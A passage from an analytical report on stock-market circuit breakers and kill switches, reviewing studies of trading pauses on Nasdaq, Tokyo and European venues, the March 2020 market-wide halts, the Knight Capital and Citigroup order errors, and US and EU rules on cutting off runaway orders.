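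The Working Group's argument is stronger against a different claim, that fear of the halt drove prices below what the news justified. On three of the four days the index closed below the 7% threshold, which makes a temporary overshoot unlikely. The exception was 18 March, when a magnet effect also had the best chance to appear because traders had hours to watch the index approach the threshold. The near miss on 11 March is evidence against a very strong pull, but a threshold can make a halt more likely without making it certain.

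The relief that the World Federation of Exchanges, or WFE, found after the March halts is also compatible with hurried selling before them.

### Which rules make early selling more likely?

A narrow threshold makes a halt more likely, and a long closure makes it more expensive to be caught in one. Both give traders more reason to sell early, and China's rule combined them.

| | First halt | Fall that closes the market for the day | Distance between them |
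|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7% | 2 points |
| United States | 7%, for 15 minutes | 20% | 13 points |
| South Korea | 8%, for 20 minutes plus an auction | 20% | 12 points |

The distance between thresholds matters because, after the first halt, traders know the next threshold is closer. In the United States and South Korea, another temporary halt comes before the threshold that ends trading for the day, so traders who miss the chance to sell after the first halt can usually sell later that day. The older American rule was more like China's. On 27 October 1997, the market reached the second threshold and closed only 24 minutes after the first halt ended. Goldstein and Kavajecz studied trading on the NYSE that month and found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect, according to Jian and colleagues.

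On this evidence, narrow thresholds and day-long closures are more worrying than brief halts after large falls. There may be a magnet effect at the American 7% threshold, but it is probably weaker than in China, and nobody has cleanly separated it from the volatility of a bad day.

Another option is to stop using price falls as the trigger. Chen recommends that regulators look for more direct signs of disorderly trading. Sifat and Mohamad describe a 1992 proposal by Madhavan to base the trigger on recent trading volume and the gap between bid and ask, and to switch to an auction instead of stopping trading altogether.

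*Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models this idea mathematically for a single stock. Trading stops when an order reduces liquidity below a set minimum. In the model, volatility rises as liquidity falls, so the minimum also limits volatility. A large fall on real news would not stop trading if buyers remained willing to trade. Such a trigger might have left the market open on 18 March 2020, when liquidity was mostly close to normal just before the halt.

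Halting trading when liquidity falls to a set minimum would probably cause fewer unnecessary halts, but traders would still have a reason to sell early. Those who saw liquidity approaching the minimum could hurry to sell, and their orders would use up more of what was left. Market makers might also withdraw sooner to avoid being trapped.

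## Is trading more orderly after a halt?

The main argument for halts concerns what happens when trading restarts. Researchers usually measure volatility and the spread (the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask). Some also study price discovery, the process by which orders produce a lasting price.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

The doubt about the March 2020 halts applies to halts in general, because trading tends to calm down after an extreme moment even without a halt. Suppose a stock's price moves by 1% a minute just before a halt and 0.4% a minute just after it. In a before-and-after comparison, the halt appears to have reduced price movement by 60%. But if similar stocks went from 1% to 0.3% without a halt, the halt left trading more volatile than it would otherwise have been.

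Comparing halted stocks with all other stocks is biased in the opposite direction, because halted stocks have usually had dramatic news that makes them more volatile for the rest of the morning whether or not trading stops.

Comparing halted stocks with stocks that almost reached the threshold can bias the results, because a stock counts as a near miss only if its price then stalled or turned back. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, using an invented threshold of 7% on the London Stock Exchange, where the real thresholds they studied were 10% or more. Stocks that crossed 7% were 29 percentage points more likely to keep moving in the same direction than stocks that stopped between 6% and 7%. They were also more volatile afterwards, although crossing 7% did not halt trading.

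Two methods can give better answers. The first, a difference-in-differences study, compares how much trading changed around halts with how much it changed around similar events without a halt, and treats the difference as the effect of the halt.

An instrumental-variables study uses a factor that changes the likelihood of a halt but has no other influence on how the stock trades afterwards. If trading differs between stocks for which this factor made a halt likely and stocks for which it made one unlikely, the halts must have caused the difference.

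### Rougher trading after Nasdaq pauses

Hautsch and Horvath used difference-in-differences in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (working paper 2017, journal article 2019). They collected all 1,513 trading pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, under both the original single-stock rule and LULD. They analysed the 195 pauses, in 166 stocks, that had enough trading for reliable measurement and no other pause within two hours.

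The comparison period was January 2009 to May 2010, before the pauses existed. In that period, the same stocks moved more than 5% within five minutes on 1,755 occasions. Each pause was matched with about nine of these moves in the same stock and the same direction.

After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a comparable price move without one, and it stayed higher for about 30 minutes. Spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. Trading volume was about double.

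The pauses helped price discovery, but only after sharp rises. The orders waiting during a pause imply a price at which they would match. Hautsch and Horvath compared this implied price with the first price after the pause that held steady for at least ten minutes. After a sharp rise, the two converged within a minute of the pause starting. In the earlier period, without pauses, prices stayed below their eventual level for about three and a half minutes. After sharp falls, prices without a pause were already close to their eventual level, so a pause had little to improve.

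This part of the study also leaves out 37 of the 195 pauses because no steady price emerged within the following hour. Those pauses were presumably among the most unsettled.

Because the adjustment was fast, Hautsch and Horvath concluded that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts, and that regulators could shorten the five-minute pause. A shorter pause would suit trading programs that only have to recalculate a price, but it would give people even less time to find a fault.

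The doubling of volatility probably overstates the harm. Under the original rule a stock paused only after a 10% move, but the comparison group includes moves of just over 5%, so the paused stocks may have suffered larger shocks. They were also more volatile than the comparison group in the half hour before the pause, and their spreads were already about 10% wider. Hautsch and Horvath attribute this to the magnet effect. But the paused stocks may also have been under more stress from the start, in which case some of the later volatility would have happened without a pause.

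### Calmer trading after delayed openings in Tokyo

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided comparing different periods in their study of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where a stock pauses if its next trade would be too far from its last price. About 86% of these pauses come at the morning opening. The exchange then delays the stock's first trade, keeps accepting orders and widens the permitted price range every three minutes. Trading starts as soon as orders match at a price within the range, typically after about three minutes.

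Trading in Toyota shares paused on 13 March 2020, as did trading in the shares of nearly every other large Japanese company. At 9:00 a.m. orders for Toyota shares would have matched at ¥5,850, 7.3% below the previous close. Buyers arrived during the pause, and trading began at 9:09 at ¥5,926.

The instrument comes from the permitted range, which is a fixed number of yen for each price band. A stock that closed between ¥700 and ¥999 may open up to ¥15 away from that price, while one that closed between ¥1,000 and ¥1,499 may open up to ¥30 away. A stock that closed at ¥990 therefore pauses after a move of about 1.5%, but one that closed at ¥1,010 pauses after a move of about 3%. A company is much the same at either price, so whether a given piece of news causes a pause is partly luck.

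Kasahara and Yamada used data on the 500 most valuable companies from January 2014 to March 2021, about 873,000 daily openings in all. Stocks paused at 8.9% of them. Each extra percentage point of distance to the threshold lowered the chance of a pause by 8.3 percentage points and raised volatility in the first 30 minutes of trading by about 3.1%. If distance affects volatility only through pauses, then

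**effect of a pause on the logarithm of volatility = 0.031 ÷ (−0.083) ≈ −0.37**

which is a reduction of about 31%. An ordinary regression on the same data gives the opposite answer, with volatility about 17% higher after pauses, because big news causes both the pauses and the volatility.

The effect fades during the morning. In the half hour starting 90 minutes after the first trade, a pause lowers volatility by only about 10%. Some of the early effect may reflect the time of day, because a paused stock starts trading a few minutes late and its first 30 minutes of trading exclude the most hectic moments after 9:00.

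Spreads narrowed by 7.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with an average spread of 17.1. This result is less reliable than the volatility estimate, which ranges from 31% to 42% with different adjustments. The spread result depends on an adjustment for tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. Without that adjustment, the estimated narrowing is 50 basis points, which is impossible because the average spread is about a third of that. The adjusted figure is plausible, but the gap between the two shows that a stock's price level affects spreads in ways unrelated to pauses.

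Kasahara and Yamada also say that pauses help price discovery, but their instrumental-variables estimates support only the weaker claim that opening prices after a pause are about as accurate as other opening prices.

The order records suggest that the pauses work mainly by bringing in new orders against the initial price move, at prices good enough to shift the matching price. About 14% of the move had reversed by the time trading began. Cancelled orders on the other side contributed less to this reversal.

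The records do not show who placed those orders. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024) separated traders by speed. They found that slower traders, and firms that use high-speed trading for only part of their business, supplied liquidity and used halts to dampen price moves. High-frequency traders stopped acting as market makers and traded more aggressively with the trend. Slower traders may also use computers, so this does not establish that people made the decisions.

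Pauses in Tokyo helped less when conditions were worse.

| Condition | Reduction in volatility when it applies | Reduction otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight market move among the largest 10% | 16% | 39% |
| Stock fell overnight | 24% | 37% |
| Stock's volatility the day before among the highest 10% | 23% | 33% |

Kasahara and Yamada explain this by saying that traders hesitate to buy into a falling market because they fear further losses. They say the benefit is weakest in broad downturns, but the test in the first row includes large market rises as well as falls. Once they allowed for whether the stock itself had fallen, a fall in the whole market made no clear further difference.

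### Other venues and other stocks in Europe

European exchanges set their own rules for halting individual stocks, so a stock can pause on one exchange and keep trading elsewhere. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, examined 8,896 halts on 20 trading venues between April and December 2016 (*Market impacts of circuit breakers*, 2020).

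In their main comparison, Guillaumie and colleagues set the ten minutes after each of about 4,250 halts against the ten minutes before it. Volatility was 1.7 basis points lower on average after the halt, and spreads were 0.8 basis points wider. In the first two minutes, spreads were 3.4 basis points wider, and volatility had not clearly changed. The researchers acknowledge that they have no comparison group for these results.

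On 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, many stocks halted several times in a row. Spreads were 60 basis points narrower after the last halt in a run than before the first, and volatility was 24 basis points lower. The more extreme the conditions at the start, the larger the improvement one would expect even if the halts did nothing, so these figures don't establish that halts work best in a crisis.

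By one estimate, the auction that ends a halt resolves 34% of the uncertainty about a stock's price, compared with 12% for the auctions that some exchanges hold every day at noon. The comparison is rough because the noon auctions happen in calmer markets.

Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a stock halted on its main exchange, trading nearly stopped on smaller venues that stayed open. Traders there cancelled more orders than they entered, and the typical spread widened from 40 to 110 basis points. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. When a smaller venue halted a stock instead, traders sent 28% more orders to the main exchange, and spreads there did not widen.

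Volatility on the smaller venues fell by 70% during the hidden halts, but only because hardly anyone was trading. Low volatility is therefore poor evidence of an orderly market unless spreads and volume are also normal. The result also weakens the objection that halting a stock on every exchange at once, as American markets do, denies investors the chance to trade elsewhere. The European experience suggests that they would have found few good prices there.

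A halt may also affect stocks that keep trading. In a Bank of England paper, Brugler and colleagues compared 169 halts in London in July and August 2011 with 135 near misses, in which a stock came within one percentage point of its threshold but did not cross it for at least 15 minutes. They matched each halt with the five near misses closest to it in date and time. To avoid the bias in near misses, they measured the roughly 600 other stocks instead of the halted one.

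In the 15 minutes after a halt began, volatility in the other stocks was about 7% lower than after a near miss, and spreads were about 0.9% narrower. The fall in volatility is about a seventh of a standard deviation. The paper reports it as half a standard deviation because it divides a change in logarithms by the standard deviation of the unlogged variable.

The evidence for even this smaller effect is weak. The volatility result is only just statistically significant. The other stocks were already about 3% less volatile before the halts than before the near misses, although that difference could be due to chance.

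An earlier paper, *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (Brugler and Linton, 2014), suggests that halts may not improve trading in the halted stock but can keep poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks in a falling market. By contrast, according to Brugler and colleagues, Cui and Gozluklu studied 54 American pauses and found large price moves and heavy trading in other stocks.

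The London data also include no crisis as severe as 24 August 2015, when pauses in some funds made others harder to value and hedge. Although halting one troubled stock may protect the rest of the market, halting hundreds of related securities at different times can harm it.

### The market-wide halts of March 2020

Two studies of the four American market-wide halts reach broadly favourable conclusions but disagree about trading conditions just after the market reopened.

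*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses difference-in-differences and records of individual trades. Volatility rose and spreads widened immediately after trading resumed. Volume rose too, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market.

Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose of a halt. The Brady report expressed the hope that halts would attract bargain hunters, and the extra purchases are consistent with that. But an investor who had to sell in the first minutes after the reopening would have faced wider spreads than without the halt.

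*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, is more positive. It found steadier returns, lower trading costs, less selling pressure and more informative prices. It also reports that traders held back just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect. The Federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the answer.

The study's method is a bigger problem than the Federation's interest in the result. According to the Federation's 2022 press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the study compares conditions before and after each halt. The MWCB Working Group's claim that the halts calmed the market has the same weakness. Trading costs after a halt could easily be lower than in the frantic minutes before it and still be higher than they would have been without it, so the two studies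 need not contradict each other.

The Federation found that firms that supply liquidity were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single stocks. This finding is more credible than its others because it is less favorable to halts. Kasahara and Yamada similarly found that pauses in Tokyo helped least when the whole market had moved sharply.

### Why the studies disagree

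| Study | Design | Market | Kind of halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath | Difference-in-differences, using price moves from before the rules | Nasdaq, 2010–2014 | Five-minute pause in one stock | Volatility about double for 30 minutes; spreads about 20% wider for an hour |
| Kasahara and Yamada | Instrumental variable | Tokyo, 2014–2021 | Delayed opening of one stock, typically three minutes | Volatility 31% lower; spreads 7.6 basis points narrower |
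| Guillaumie and colleagues | Before and after | 20 European venues, 2016 | Halt in one stock or fund on one venue | Volatility 1.7 basis points lower; spreads 0.8 wider |
| Brugler and colleagues | Matching with near misses | London, 2011 | Halt in one stock, effect on others | Volatility about 7% lower; spreads about 0.9% narrower |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | Difference-in-differences | United States, March 2020 | Market-wide halt | Volatility higher and spreads wider at first; more buying of hard-hit stocks |
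| *Circuit breakers and market quality* | Before and after | United States, March 2020 | Market-wide halt | Returns steadier; trading costs and selling pressure lower |

The studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Both before-and-after studies start from an extreme moment, so trading was likely to be calmer afterwards whatever effect the halts had. But this cannot explain why the Tokyo and Nasdaq studies have different results, because both used methods meant to correct for it.

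Kasahara and Yamada offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The first is that Hautsch and Horvath took their comparison from an earlier period, and the mix of traders, including high-frequency firms, may have changed since then. The second is that the two rules respond to different events. Tokyo's thresholds are tight enough to pause trading in large, heavily traded companies after small price moves, while American pauses require bigger moves and mostly affect smaller stocks. Company size is the weaker part of this argument, because Hautsch and Horvath required active trading, which tilted their sample slightly towards large companies.

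The size of the shock and the timing of the pause are more convincing reasons. Most Tokyo pauses add a few minutes to an opening auction that was already under way, and they end as soon as enough opposing orders arrive. A Nasdaq pause interrupts continuous trading for at least five minutes after a violent move. The 31% reduction also applies only to stocks whose pause depended on exactly where the threshold lay, mostly those that had moved by about 1.5% to 3%, so it is weak evidence of how a pause affects a stock that has just lost 15%.

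The Tokyo study has the stronger method, but the Nasdaq study and the difference-in-differences study of March 2020 are closer to the emergencies that American regulators designed their halts for. In the latter two studies, trading was less orderly just after it resumed.

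## What do kill switches require, and do they stop runaway orders?

Halts and pauses stop everyone from trading a stock, but they do not repair a faulty program at one firm. The program continues sending orders when the stock reopens, and can send them into the reopening auction.

A program can also lose millions of dollars without triggering a pause. If it repeatedly buys 100 shares at the ask, $25.02, and sells them at the bid, $25.00, it loses $2 per round trip. At ten round trips a second in each of 150 stocks, the firm loses $3,000 a second, or $10.8 million an hour, while every price stays well inside its LULD band.

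A kill switch cuts off the firm instead, and staff can use it before they know what is wrong. Diagnosis drops out of the time they need:

**time to cut off = time to detect + time to decide + time to act**

In the earlier example of a firm losing $50,000 a second, the staff spent eight of the 14 minutes finding the faulty program. If they had first cut off all the firm's trading, they would have needed only six minutes and could have looked for the bug afterwards. The firm would have lost $18 million instead of the $30 million that ruined it.

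### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its losses to a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new NYSE service for small investors, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. Because of an untested change in 2005, the function no longer stopped after filling an order.

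When the market opened on 1 August, the server sent millions of orders while processing 212 from customers. Within 45 minutes Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The first sign of the fault came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the opening, when Knight's systems began sending staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

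Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which left the old function active on those too.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The faulty orders added an average of about $2.5 million of positions a second that morning, so a working limit would have stopped them almost immediately. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

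Price-based controls did not stop the orders in time. The Industry Working Group (2012), which brought together exchanges, brokers and investment firms after the Knight incident, told the SEC that prices had not moved enough to trigger pauses before the harm was done, or to let exchanges cancel the trades. This is broadly right, although in 37 stocks the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Pauses then required a 10% move within five minutes, and Knight's orders continued for 45 minutes.

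If the losses came at a constant rate, $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, which gives a rough idea of what a cut-off would have saved.

| Cut-off after | Unwanted positions, bought and sold short | Loss | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.7 billion | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million | $307 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $6.65 billion | $460 million | none |

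The constant rate probably overstates the loss from an early cut-off, because the failed repair is likely to have sped up the faulty orders and a large position costs more per share to sell than a small one. If the loss on each dollar of positions grew with the square root of their total size, a common rule of thumb, Knight would have lost about $17 million with a cut-off after five minutes and $89 million with one after fifteen.

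### What the rules require

Knight was already legally required to have an automatic stop. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

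The rule does not mention a kill switch, and it lets each broker decide how high to set its limits. KOR Trading (2012), a consulting firm, complained that the rule was vague about how much capital a firm could put at risk. Knight's problem was instead how it reviewed its controls. The SEC found that Knight had checked whether its existing controls worked but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one desk traded on leftover test data, and afterward it fixed only that desk's system.

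The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, mostly adds advice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification. It also cites a 2015 notice on supervising trading algorithms, which recommends practices without creating new legal duties. However, FINRA does require people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with it.

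In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required trading firms, clearing firms and exchanges to limit orders and have systems for cancelling them. The industry objected, above all to a clause that would have given the CFTC access to firms' source code. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted three principles that let futures exchanges choose their own controls. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading. It must apply its controls to every electronic order before the order trades, and it must promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC.

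The European Union went further. Under MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality". The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every trading venue. To be able to stop one source of orders and leave the rest running, it must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, which Knight's staff did not know.

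RTS 6 also requires a second stop that fits Knight's fault even better. Firms must count how many times a strategy repeats, and after a set number of executions the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, requires trading venues to limit how many orders a member can send per second, reject unusually large orders and be able to suspend a member. Venues must also be able to cancel a member's waiting orders when the member asks because it cannot do so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension. The EU's law database lists RTS 7 as in force, although ESMA proposed in April 2025 to recast it with new requirements for circuit breakers.

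| Rules or tools | Who they apply to | Mandatory | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | US brokers | Automatic blocks on orders above preset limits and on apparent errors | Level of the limits |
| FINRA's 2015 notice | US brokers | Nothing new | Whether to follow the recommended practices |
| NYSE's risk tools, as proposed | NYSE members | Nothing | Whether to use them, and at what limits |
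| CFTC principles | US futures exchanges | Exchange controls on every electronic order | Which controls |
| RTS 6 | EU trading firms | Ability to cancel any or all waiting orders at once | Design of the switch |
| RTS 7 | EU trading venues | Ability to suspend a member and cancel its waiting orders | Level of most limits |

### From the limit to the reconnection

The SEC held a roundtable on trading technology on 2 October 2012. The Industry Working Group's proposal for it set out most of the steps of a cut-off. Each exchange would track a broker's exposure during the day:

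**exposure = sum over all stocks of |shares bought − shares sold| × price**

If a broker buys 100 shares at $10 and sells 40, it has $600 of exposure in that stock. If it also sells short 100 shares of a $5 stock and buys back 20, it has another $400, for a total of $1,000.

The broker would agree exposure limits with the exchange, which would send automatic alerts as the broker's exposure reached set percentages of those limits. The broker could then look into the cause and raise the limit if the trading was intentional. If exposure passed the limit, the exchange would shut down the broker's connection and restore it only after an authorised person at the broker had confirmed by voice that trading could resume.

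Early data suggested to the Industry Working Group that a kill switch triggered by a limit on net exposure would have helped in recent incidents. But this switch would miss a program that repeatedly buys and sells the same shares, because its net exposure stays close to zero. The program that lost $10.8 million an hour traded this way and would never have reached the limit. The Working Group was also considering triggers based on trading volume, which would catch such a program.

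The other weakness is that each exchange sees only its own trades. If Knight's orders had been spread evenly over ten exchanges, a limit of $500 million at each would have stopped Knight after 34 minutes. A single limit of $500 million across all ten would have stopped it in less than three and a half minutes. For the longer term, the Working Group suggested a combined control at DTCC, the company that clears and settles American stock trades.

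Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If Knight had been cut off after five minutes, it would still have had about $0.7 billion of unwanted positions. A firm that has lost its connection may also have no way to sell such positions. The European rules deal with this problem more fully than the American proposal did.

| Step | Industry proposal, 2012 | RTS 6 and RTS 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Broker and exchange together | Firm sets its own; venue adds limits on order size and rate |
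| What triggers the cut-off | Exposure above the limit | Firm's decision, repeated executions, or suspension by the venue |
| Who else can ask for it | No one named | Clearing firm, clearing house (if its rules allow) or regulator |
| Waiting orders | Exchange closes the connection | Firm, or the venue in set cases, cancels them |
| Open positions | No provision | Firm must have other arrangements for managing them |
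| Who may reconnect | Authorised person at the broker, with the exchange's agreement | Designated member of staff, after an automatic stop for repetition |

RTS 6 also requires that a firm can shut down an algorithm without making the market disorderly. This can conflict with the duty to cancel all orders at once, for example if a large market maker withdraws from hundreds of stocks at the same time. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that firms do not need a single button for all their systems. They can combine switches with procedures and stop in stages, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any part of them.

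### Who should set the limit?

Soon after Knight, in late 2012, two American exchange operators, Direct Edge and Bats, introduced automated and manual kill switches, according to Markets Media's *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*. The exchanges had still not agreed on a common switch for stocks after a year of trying, according to their joint statement, which Mondo Visione published after a meeting with the SEC in September 2013. The options exchanges, which already had kill switches, agreed to improve them. No common switch for stocks appears to have followed.

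Most firms supported kill switches in principle but did not want to be cut off by mistake. For example, a market maker might have just bought $50 million of shares and be about to sell futures as a hedge when the switch trips. If the market falls 2% before the firm can reconnect, it loses $1 million even though its software was working correctly. Exchanges also have trouble telling a runaway algorithm from one that is sending many legitimate orders.

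Firms therefore wanted to choose their own limits. Critics told Markets Media that the limits would be too high to ever take effect, or that the switches would be too slow to matter. A firm has a reason to set a loose limit, because it bears the whole cost of a false alarm but shares the cost of a real fault with other traders, such as those who got worse prices because of Knight's orders. But Knight's owners bore most of the loss from its faulty orders, and the risk of such a loss gives firms a strong incentive to have some limit.

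NYSE let firms choose their own limits. The tools it proposed, described in Markets Media's *Stronger Trading Safeguards Needed*, let a member sort its orders into groups, monitor each group's exposure and block or cancel a whole group at once. The member could also ask the exchange to block new orders automatically at a limit it chose. KOR Trading had wanted exchanges to impose a backstop based on each broker's capital, which would have prevented meaningless limits but would not have accounted for the firm's hedges.

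The August 2015 sell-off gave the firms' argument some support, because risk caps stopped sound trading programs just when the market needed buyers.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what followed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in markets, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks.

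Citigroup's order system used soft blocks, which a trader could override, and hard blocks, which no trader could. The mistake set off 711 warnings in one pop-up window, 65 of them hard and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list, then accepted a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion.

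A missing price had made the mistake harder to see. It was a British bank holiday and a data feed was down, so the system valued each unit at −1 instead of $7,684.40. The trader checked the total and saw −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. One soft block checked the value of the whole basket, but without the price it could only report that the value was unavailable.

The hard blocks and other automatic controls stopped most of the orders:

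| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Orders created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped 94% of the total by value. They let through $24.6 billion of orders, more than 400 times what the trader had intended to sell. The trader cancelled the rest after $1.4 billion had been sold, about 24 times the intended amount. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

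The trading algorithm also happened to give the trader more time, because it was designed to spread orders over the rest of the day and sent only small pieces to the market at first. Trading began at 8:56:40. About ten minutes later, at 9:07, the trader noticed a large and growing short position on a risk screen. The trader then found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10:30, about three and a half minutes after noticing the position.

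Other staff could have noticed the error sooner. In the first six seconds the trading system generated 284 alerts about very large orders, but the team that normally watched them was on leave. The colleagues covering for that team did not escalate the alerts and spent part of the time calling other desks to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team emailed at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

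If a person had reacted to the first alerts and taken the same three and a half minutes to stop the orders, Citigroup would have sold roughly $0.4 billion of shares instead of $1.4 billion, assuming it sold at a constant pace. Much of the fall in prices might already have happened by then. Faster alerts would not have helped, because Citigroup's came within about the five seconds that RTS 6 allows.

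A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the mistake before Citigroup sold any shares. The bank's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the bank did not install one in London until 11 days after the incident. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million, and the PRA noted that it had repeatedly warned the bank about its trading controls.

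That limit is relevant to the older dispute over loose thresholds. At $4 billion, it was almost 70 times the intended sale, so it would rarely have interfered with a trader's work, yet the mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. Even a generous limit can catch a gross error if it applies to the whole order before trading starts. However, the $4 billion limit would have allowed a mistaken order for $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup actually sold.

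Other limits were too loose to have much effect. One control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from where the order started. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The hard block on individual orders was $2 billion, and the bank cut it to $250 million within days of the incident.

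### Few public successes

Citigroup's suspensions are among the best-documented cases of automatic cut-offs working, though they worked only in part. There appears to be no comparably detailed public account of an American exchange's kill switch stopping a runaway program. This is only weak evidence that the switches fail, because regulators publish long notices about firms that lose hundreds of millions of dollars or disturb a market, while a firm whose switch trips after two seconds has little to report and no reason to publicize its bug.

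After Citigroup's orders caused a crash in Nordic markets, European regulators reviewed firms' controls on outgoing orders across the EU in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". The briefing, which is not binding, advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm whenever they change the logic of its kill switch. It also says that a firm using another company's algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

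The review covered whether firms had controls and how they managed them. Measuring how well cut-offs work would require data on how often they trip, how many trips are false alarms, and how much each firm had lost by the time its cut-off tripped. The LULD operating committee publishes yearly counts of limit states and pauses, but nobody appears to publish equivalent counts for kill switches.

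## Did people use the time to correct anything?

People have used trading stops to find new prices, coordinate with other exchanges and decide which trades to cancel. There appears to be no public account of anyone finding and repairing a faulty trading algorithm during a five-minute pause or a 15-minute halt. The best-documented repairs were to the market's own systems, and they took about half an hour or longer.

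The table gives rough estimates of what people can do during each kind of stop. The estimates are based on the cases below and on the Citigroup case, in which a trader took three and a half minutes to find and cancel a mistyped order after noticing something was wrong.

| Length | Example | Detection | Diagnosis | Decision | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Futures pause, 2010 | Programs only | No | Programs only | No |
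| 15 seconds | Limit state | If someone is already watching | No | Whether to cancel one order | No |
| 5 minutes | Trading pause in one stock | Yes | Simple mistakes | Within one firm | Cancelling orders or cutting off a program |
| 15 minutes | Market-wide halt | Yes | If the cause is obvious | Between exchanges already in contact | Rarely, for software |
| Hours | Nasdaq halt, 2013 | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |

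### Five seconds in the futures market

The futures exchange CME has a safeguard called stop logic, which pauses trading when a burst of orders would move the price too far at once. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Stop logic was triggered during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official report on the crash.

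Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of the main S&P 500 futures contracts. The program and other investors selling for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 in total, while investors buying for longer-term reasons bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 stop logic halted trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and first the futures and then SPY began to recover.

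Five seconds is barely enough time to read a headline, so programs almost certainly did most of the repricing. The fund manager's program, one of the main sources of the selling, kept running until 2:51, more than five minutes after the pause. Prices were therefore recovering before anyone had stopped it.

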